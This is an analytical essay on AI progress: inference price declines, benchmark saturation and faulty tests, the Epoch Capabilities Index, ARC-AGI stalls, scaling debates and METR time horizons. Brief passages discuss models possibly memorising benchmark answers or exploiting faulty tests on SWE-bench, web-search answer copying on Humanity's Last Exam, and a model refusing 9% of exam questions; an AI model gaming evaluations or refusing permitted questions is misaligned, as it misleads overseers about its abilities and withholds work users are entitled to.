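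Some of the fall in price came from competition, which can't lower prices further once sellers have no profit margin left. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much above cost. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better methods. The uncertainty is large. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the estimate based on science questions.

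In September 2026, Epoch AI published a higher estimate for the total fall, 13 times a year. A task that costs $1,000 today would become cheaper as follows:

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (better methods only) | $333 | $111 | $37 |
| 5 times | $200 | $40 | $8 |
| 10 times | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 13 times | $77 | $6 | $0.46 |

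If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. The cost of the 40-hour task in the earlier example would fall in one year from $3,200 to between $320 and $640, or from 80% of the human cost to between 8% and 16%. This assumes that long agent tasks get cheaper as fast as benchmark questions, which nobody has shown.

The price of a given level of performance is unlikely to fall at a constant rate. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Sustained for a year, the first rate would cut the cost 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. Epoch tentatively suggests that whoever reaches a new level first can charge extra until competitors arrive. Gundlach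 and colleagues found a similar difference between hard and easy targets. The price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the same report, gives a striking example. A model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could answer about 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop according to the report.

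### Why most users save less

These figures apply to someone who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead estimates how list prices changed across the whole market, after adjusting for the models' ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, a factor of only 1.7. Half of the fall came in two months when important new models appeared. The adjusted price didn't fall over the first seven months of 2026.

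Per completed task, the result depends on the period and the method:

| Months covered | Estimated yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | 36% rise |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | 120% rise |
| March to July 2026 | 38% fall |

All three estimates have error ranges that include both a rise and a fall, the same reason Zhu withdrew an earlier per-task result. The main weakness is that Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's report. The estimates therefore can't refute Epoch's 13-fold figure, but they show how little we can learn from public data about what ordinary users pay for finished work.

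Benchmarks may also exaggerate the savings. Epoch AI notes, as a caveat to its own argument, that small models that learned from larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the estimated yearly drop in price per token decreased to about 30%, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

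At the frontier, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost of running GPQA Diamond fixed, scores improved only about half as fast, so roughly half of the measured progress on that test came with higher spending.

Higher spending mattered much less on competition mathematics. This seems to conflict with Ord's figure of 92%, but Ord held the number of tokens fixed, while Gundlach and colleagues held the cost fixed. Because tokens were getting cheaper, a model could write several times more for the same money, and gains from the extra reasoning would count as progress at constant cost.

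### How rented ability becomes owned

Part of the fall in price happens because developers train models on the results of expensive inference. The process has four steps:

1. A model spends a lot of compute on a problem, through long reasoning or many attempts.
2. A checker, such as a set of tests for a program, picks out the outputs that worked.
3. The developer trains the same model, or a smaller one, on those outputs.
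4. The trained model succeeds more often on the first attempt, or with less reasoning.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, so a user who can check the answers needs ten attempts on average. If training on the successful attempts raises the rate to 50%, the average falls to two. At 10 cents an attempt, this saves 80 cents per problem, so if the selection and training cost $1 million, they pay for themselves after 1.25 million problems. Training the ability into the parameters is therefore worthwhile for common tasks, while rare ones may depend on repeated attempts for longer.

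Reinforcement learning on checked answers is a version of this process. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it roughly doubled Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score on AIME 2024, while training on a larger model's solutions roughly quadrupled it. Kim and colleagues applied the same principle to pretraining by moving most of an ensemble's benefit into one small model.

Ord's breakdown suggests that one round of training can add little ability at a given answer length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only four to nine points at equal length, and the rest of its improvement required longer answers. The FrontierMath results, which cover a longer period, are more encouraging, since the number of tokens needed for the same score fell by almost 90% in eight months. But that comparison is between different models, and better pretraining may account for some of the drop.

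Some tasks require a minimum amount of inference compute. Redwood Research observes that a model could in principle give a numerical answer to a mathematics problem in a single token, but it can't write a piece of software in fewer tokens than a concise version of the code takes. According to Epoch AI, a network below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent either, however it is trained. Training a model on its own outputs also requires a way of recognising good ones, because otherwise the developer would train it on its mistakes as well.

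### When more inference stops paying

How much inference compute helps varies greatly between tasks and models. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, tested ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal mathematical proofs. On some tasks, the models could test and revise their work for up to 12 hours. Each model's score at any moment was that of its best verified solution so far, so it could never fall.

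Average scores kept rising in every category, from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 between the early and final checkpoints. But the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. The average can therefore keep rising even when half of the runs have stopped making progress.

A model's early score was a poor guide to how much it would gain later. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began at similar levels and then moved apart. On tasks about making computer systems faster, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had each made at least 91% of their gains by 60% of the budget, not counting the first fifth of the run. GLM 5.2 had made only about 72% of its gains by then.

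Zheng and colleagues also looked for abilities associated with late improvement. In systems and software engineering, models that did well on benchmarks of large coding projects tended to finish with high scores. Those that did well on scientific reasoning were more likely to still be improving near the end. These patterns are only hints, since each category had just five models.

A user can save a lot of time by stopping a run at the right moment. The researchers built a rule that uses a run's progress so far to predict how much more it will gain, and stops the run when the further gain no longer seems worthwhile. In tests on recorded runs, the rule kept about 91% of the full score on one benchmark and 92% on the other with half the time.

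Extra inference can make answers worse when the method for choosing among them is poor. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. If the user takes the majority answer, accuracy falls to 35% with three attempts and about 2% with 101. An automatic test that recognised the right answer would almost certainly find it among the 101 attempts. Writing more can also spoil an answer that was already complete, as it did when the trained Qwen model repeated its request for facts about axolotls.

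More reasoning is also wasted on tasks that a model can already do. In the coding runs from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, success rates on four of the five tasks were near the maximum at almost every level of effort. The exception was one of those four, which the agent solved 47% of the time at low effort when given only the original bug report. Higher effort raised the rate to 99%. Ten better-structured descriptions of the same task gave an overall rate of 99.6%, so improving the instructions once did as much as extra thinking on every run.

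## When a benchmark is saturated, has AI stopped improving?

Once models are good enough, any benchmark scored as a percentage leaves little room for higher scores, as with the coding tasks just described. Scores then level off whether or not the models are still improving.

In mathematics and coding, saturation meant that AI systems could do more than the benchmark could measure. Coding models that were only a few points apart near the top of one benchmark were much further apart on a harder one. The best evidence of further progress comes from newer tests and from an index that combines many of them, though neither directly measures how useful the models are.

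### Why a percentage has to flatten

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) double every year:

| Year | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points | Score if 10% of tasks are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | | 45% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17 | 60% |
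| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 13 | 72% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 9 | 80% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 5 | 85% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 3 | 87% |

The yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 3, although the model improves by the same factor each year. Near the top, the failure rate is more informative than the score. It still roughly halves in the last year, from 6% to 3%.

The last column shows what happens when a tenth of the tasks are impossible to get right, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or a test program rejects correct work. Scores then level off at 90%, and someone who didn't know about the faults could easily mistake this for a limit on the models' abilities. Faults can also raise scores, for example when a test program accepts broken code.

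Some measures, such as METR's time horizon and the Elo rating, have no maximum, although METR needs ever longer tasks to keep measuring time horizons. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, rises when a model wins head-to-head comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives both a percentage score and an Elo rating for a test of office work. Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% against a marking scheme and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 had the slightly higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785. Elo ratings only show which model does better, so a reader can't tell from them what either model can do.

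### FrontierMath and its corrected answers

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, went from nearly untouched to saturated in 14 months:

| Date | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 88% | Corrected |
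| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last scores come from a 2026 article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The others come, in order, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from Digital Applied (2026). The dates for the two GPT-5 models are their release dates. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI rounds the model's score to 98% and claims that it "saturates" the tier.

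In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that corrected 135 problems across all tiers and removed 12 more, together about two in five of the total. According to Digital Applied, scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, which suggests that the old version had been marking right answers wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier case from January 2026, when Epoch AI found a fault in how its grader handled one problem and gave several models credit for answers they had got right.

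If two in five problems had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the original test would have been about 60%. On that rough assumption, the launch score of 5% would be equivalent to about 8% on a test without errors, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to about 63%. The corrections therefore probably explain part of the jump between March and June 2026, but they can't explain most of the rise from under 10% to nearly 100%.

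Training on the test problems is another possible explanation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see (7 of 28) and 55% of those it couldn't (11 of 20). Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant, and training on the visible problems would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. This comparison predates Astra, but the corrected set has 43 problems, so at least 15 of the held-back ones should still be in it. Astra missed only about one problem in the whole set, so it must have solved nearly all of the held-back ones.

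AI systems can clearly solve much harder mathematics problems with definite, checkable answers than they once could. Tier 4 can't measure how much further the models could go, or how well they choose problems and write proofs. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Open problems won't run out, but they vary so much in difficulty and importance that counting the solved ones isn't a very good measure either.

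### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests check each fix. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to pass 80%, scoring 80.9% in November 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5 to take on ChatGPT and Gemini*. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% (R&D World, 2026).

Epoch AI's page about SWE-bench Verified describes an audit of the benchmark that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

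The 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark's 500, and about 82 of them, or 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests. If no correct solution could pass a faulty test, a model could score at most about 84% without cheating. Mythos 5 failed only about 23 problems, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones. A faulty test may reject only some correct solutions, so some of Mythos 5's solutions may have happened to match what the tests required. It may also have memorized the original fixes. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, so the climb from the mid-80s to 95.5% is poor evidence that models got better at programming.

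Harder tests give better evidence. SWE-bench Pro is a more difficult successor, and FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, tests demanding coding work under production standards. Using scores from R&D World and The Decoder, two Claude models released within two weeks of each other compare as follows:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gap in points | How many times better Fable's odds are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
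| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| FrontierCode | 13.4% | 29.3% | 15.9 | 2.7 |

Fable 5's lead is more than twice as large on FrontierCode as on SWE-bench Verified when measured in points, but about the same when measured in odds. Most of the apparent narrowing at the top therefore comes from the cap on scores. A reader who looked only at SWE-bench Verified would have underestimated the difference between the models.

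SWE-bench Pro also uses tests to check solutions, so some of the 20% of problems that Fable 5 missed may be faulty too. On a newer, second version of FrontierCode, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. These scores can't be compared with those on the first version, but a gain of nearly 17 points between successive models gives no sign that progress in coding is near a limit.

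### The gap left on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is not saturated. Its 2,500 questions cover mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and many are extremely specialised. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives examples such as translating ancient Palmyrene script and counting the tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports.

Models take it with or without tools such as web search and a program for running code:

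| Model | Released | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | | 65.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | | 74.2% |

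The first four results come from R&D World, which took them from the developers' own documents, and the last four come from Anthropic. The company Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, lists Opus 5.5 at 61.4% and Fable 5.1 at 59.1% in its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

A model with web search could find the exam's answers online. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had another model review every transcript, according to a page of notes also called *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a site.

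In the scores with tools, a pause could easily be mistaken for a limit. Anthropic's best result barely changed between Mythos Preview in the spring and Fable 5.1 in September, which could reasonably have suggested a ceiling of about 65%. Fable 5.1's successor scored almost nine points higher two months later.

Some of the remaining 26 points reflect faulty questions rather than missing ability. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) let reviewers approve a question without fully checking its answer if that would take more than five minutes. *HLE-Verified* (2026) lists wrong answers, ambiguous wording, and missing information among the faults. If such faults affected 10% of questions, for example, Fable 5.2 would be 16 points from the ceiling instead of 26.

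Refusals also lower some scores. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in a run by Artificial Analysis and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong, it got about 58% of the questions it answered, which is close to what Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Some of the shortfall was therefore due to policy rather than ability.

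Even a perfect score would be limited evidence, since the exam tests academic questions with known answers. A model's abilities can also be uneven. Astra nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4, but with tools it scored lower on this exam than Mythos Preview had months earlier.

### Does a flattening exam score prove a wall?

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) argues from levelling benchmark scores that scale alone is no longer the path to general AI. Shukla plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, against training compute and drew an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ operations and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵. The curve reaches 90%, his stand-in for human-level general AI, at about 10²⁵ operations and levels off near 95%. He calculates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points.

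The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that scores 90% can gain at most ten more points. The gains in score would shrink in the same way even if the models' odds of success kept doubling. Shukla also tried three other families of curve and took their agreement as support, but all three level off by design.

The numbers have problems as well:

- **The data points.** Two points can't determine how high a curve will go. Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on as much text as the 8B version, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times Shukla's figure.
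- **The exponent.** He uses 0.34 as the rate at which loss falls with compute. In the work of Hoffmann and colleagues that exponent applies to model size, and the one for compute is only about half as large. This mistake doesn't obviously favour his conclusion, since the correct value would make loss fall more slowly.
- **The gains.** Besides "1-2 percentage points", he gives rates of about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ operations, 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. If the rate falls smoothly in this way, the gains after 90% add up to about nine points, which takes the curve to 99% and well past its own ceiling.

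Shukla could still be right that scale alone isn't enough, because the models that later saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 differed from earlier ones in method as well as compute. But their success does count against his stronger claim that mathematics proves there is a wall. He partly concedes this when he remarks that a flattening graph tends to look like the end of progress just before someone invents a new axis.

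### Joining many tests into one scale

If each benchmark is informative for only a year or two, researchers need a way to connect them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They assume that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the score depends on the difference between them:

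score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The constant α is larger when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so scores rise more steeply as capability increases.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 90% on the easy one, and model B scores 50% on the hard one. Model C scores 50% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. Under the formula, A is 2.2 units above C, because the odds at 90% are 9 to 1 and e^2.2 is about 9. The hard benchmark is also 2.2 units above C, because the odds at 10% are 1 to 9. B is level with the hard benchmark, so A and B are equally capable.

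Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them for the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Globaia explains. Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive, so old scores can shift by a few points.

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* that the best score had been growing by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month but were cautious about their detection method. It reported a speed-up an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

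Newer data make the speed-up more believable. Using results up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the scores of leading reasoning models rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for leading models without reasoning, most of which came earlier. Its trend line, fitted to models released by June 2026, predicted a score of about 165 in early September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

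### What the index leaves out

The assumption of a single capability is only roughly true. The formula predicts most scores fairly well, but Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Astra leads the overall index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 and also scores highest on a version limited to mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on the version for software engineering.

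Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Its formula assumes that a capable enough model would score 100%, so when bad questions hold scores down, the index counts the shortfall as missing capability. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

Steady growth on this scale may not mean steady growth in useful ability. Equal gains on the index multiply the odds of solving benchmark tasks by the same factor, but nobody has shown that they are equally valuable to a user. Ho and colleagues found that their units track the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely, so linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. By their conversion, a typical year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. The index leaves out speed and price,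 and its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where answers are easy to check.

The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, is closer to paid work. In Anthropic's figures, Astra scored only 20.8% on it and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, although both were near the top of the ECI. Fable 5.2 then scored 41.3%, more than twice its predecessor's score. Useful ability may therefore lag behind a steadily rising ECI for some time and then rise quickly. The ECI could also keep rising while usefulness stalls, if developers mainly improve their systems at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

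### Which pattern would support continuation?

Low scores on a new benchmark are weak evidence that AI has stopped improving, because designers tend to choose tasks that current models fail. If AI is still improving, scores on each new, harder test should rise towards the share of its tasks that are sound, including on problems developers have never seen, and this shouldn't take much longer each time. Results on FrontierMath Tier 4 fit this pattern well, while results on the coding tests fit it less clearly because their tasks and versions keep changing.

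The opposite pattern would be scores from all the leading developers levelling off well below that share on several carefully checked tests while compute keeps growing. One such case would have been models staying near GPT-5.4 Pro's level on Tier 4 long after Epoch AI corrected the problems. A year without higher scores on a single benchmark would be much weaker evidence that AI had stopped improving, and almost no evidence if scores were already at 95%.

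Rising scores on a series of tests show that AI systems are improving, but developers usually change their methods and their compute at the same time. To attribute the improvement to compute, researchers would need to compare models built with the same method but different amounts of compute, and find that the models with more compute still score higher on the newest tests.

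## When progress stalls, how can a ceiling be told from a pause?

Even if extra compute no longer improves models built the same way, another method might still do better. In two well-known stalls, progress resumed when developers switched to a new method that also used a lot of compute.

The shape of the curve gave little warning in either case. On ARC-AGI, a better clue was that people and some much smaller systems already did well on tasks that the largest pretrained models failed.

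### Four flat years on ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can learn something new rather than recall what it has read. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy.

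Pretrained models did very badly on the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark. The foundation reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. By Ord's multiples, GPT-4 used about 4,900 times the compute of GPT-2 (70 × 70). GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, probably used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, or roughly 50,000 times as much as GPT-2, but still scored only about 10%.

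By then the stall had already ended elsewhere. In December 2024 a preview of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much inference compute. OpenAI had trained this preview on some of the benchmark's public puzzles, which may have helped. The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting. The foundation's results also show how quickly the price of a high score then fell:

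| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% | about $4,500 (estimate) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

GPT-4.5 had far more pretraining than GPT-4o but scored only about five points higher, so more pretraining didn't end the stall. Better methods that need little compute can't fully explain why it ended, because o3's score depended on how much inference compute it had. The best description is that reinforcement learning made inference compute useful for these puzzles. That counts against the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, in which larger networks are enough, and fits the weak form, in which scale matters but researchers still have to invent things.

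In mid-2024, entrants in the foundation's competition were scoring more than 50% with small models that they briefly retrained on each puzzle's own examples before answering. These systems scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o with a tiny fraction of its compute. The scores of pretrained models alone gave good reason to suspect a ceiling at the time, but the competition results show that the limit clearly came from how people were using those models rather than from neural networks themselves.

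### The next two versions

The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Base models scored about zero, and the released o3 scored about 3%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% that December at $15.72 per puzzle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% early in 2026 for under a dollar per puzzle. The second stall was much shorter than the first, and it ended without a change as obvious as the arrival of reasoning models. By then developers had a working method that they could improve, make cheaper, and give more compute.

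ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small interactive environments in which a system must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every environment, but the best frontier model at launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

In September, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The foundation got 62.7% with a standard harness it uses for every developer's models, and it treats this as the fair comparison. The 99.9% came from a harness that included features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session.

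The 37-point gap between the two scores shows that a model can appear stuck because of the software around it. The gap does not reflect progress over time. If the foundation had published only the standard score, and the next few models had also scored about 63%, readers could easily have blamed the models' training.

### The pretraining stall of 2024 and 2025

The other stall was in pretraining, the main way developers had been using compute. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

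Orion became GPT-4.5. OpenAI's launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o on every row, so more pretraining was still adding ability, though not mainly in the areas people were watching. Its largest lead over the small reasoning model was in factual knowledge, which also rose most reliably with pretraining compute in Zhang and colleagues' study of open models. In mathematics, the small reasoning model, which was cheaper and trained differently, was far ahead.

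People had also compared GPT-4.5 with earlier models that had larger increases in compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a fall of about 34% in the reducible loss. For the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, it predicts a fall of about 53%. The scaling law therefore predicted a smaller improvement for GPT-4.5 even if no ceiling was near. The calculation is rough because OpenAI has not published the compute or the loss of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5.

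GPT-5 came next, in August 2025. That September, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was the stronger model on most tests of reasoning. Epoch AI suggested that developers had found an extra dollar improved performance more when spent on reinforcement learning for a smaller model than on pretraining, and that OpenAI had not had time to scale up reinforcement learning on a very large base model. It expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

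If Epoch AI is right, the better model was trained with less compute, which is a problem for the view that ability simply follows training compute. But developers replaced extra pretraining with reinforcement learning, for which they were steeply increasing compute, and the resulting models also used more compute for each answer. Proponents of both the limits view and the scaling view can therefore cite this shift as support.

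Less is known about the larger models of 2026. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can see that the models improved but not what caused the improvement. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, METR studied the question inside Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI systems' own work on AI research.

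Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts the more dramatic forecasts, points to another explanation. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the progress. Neither explanation suggests a stall, but they differ on whether compute is responsible for the progress.

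### Who says scaling is running out?

People who say that scaling is ending give several reasons, some of which would allow rapid progress to continue.

Part of Sutskever's reason is that data is limited. At a conference in December 2024, he argued that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. He has since described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the period after it as an age of research again, "just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. He expects the next gains to come from research, with large computers still playing a part.

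Yann LeCun thinks a system that learns by predicting text will not reach human-level intelligence at any size. Transformer illustrates this concern with driving. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a licence after 50 supervised hours, while the system behind Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. LeCun proposes a model that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. A robot trained with one such model moved objects it had never seen, but only in fairly short and specific tasks. Nobody has shown that the approach can match language models on the work they already do.

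The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relies more on what company leaders say. His *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that there is another architecture to find that would bring as big a gain as transformers did over their predecessors. Marcus takes this as a retreat, and adds Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI "was not built right" and a delay to a Meta model. The xAI and Meta examples are weak evidence, since a company can struggle for many reasons. Altman's remark undercuts the view that only scale is needed, but it doesn't imply that scale has stopped helping, just as the invention of the transformer didn't.

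AI100 is a Stanford project in which a panel of experts reviews the state of AI every five years. Its 2026 panel concluded that scaling had driven the main advances since 2021 but was running into limits of data and compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, attributes these limits to a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

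Under that expectation, compute shifts partly from training to use. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said the next five should be just as surprising if that pace is sustained. The panel did not say that progress had stalled.

Another Stanford publication, the *2026 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2026), seems to contradict it. The report opens with the finding that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. Its evidence includes models that match or exceed people on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, and a rise in SWE-bench Verified scores from 60% to nearly 100% in a year.

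The SWE-bench figure is a poor choice because many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. The report's technical chapter warns that progress is outpacing evaluations and that the reliability of benchmarks is increasingly in doubt. Still, scores on several other tests rose quickly over the same period, and the claim that capabilities have not levelled off fits the Epoch Capabilities Index well. The two Stanford reports mostly answer different questions. AI100 is about whether the old source of improvement is running out, while the AI Index is about whether improvement continues.

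### How METR measures a time horizon

The strongest evidence against a general stall is METR's series of time horizons, which have no maximum score.

METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled people to attempt them. A task's length is an average of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, METR relied on an expert's value, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve of the form

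log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, meaning it succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, and its odds of success double each time the task length is halved. It would succeed on 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success would be only one hour, which is a better guide to what someone could safely hand over.

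For the best models, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (107 to 161), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year at the first rate and about 6.9-fold at the second. GPT-4.5's disappointing launch came in the middle of the faster period.

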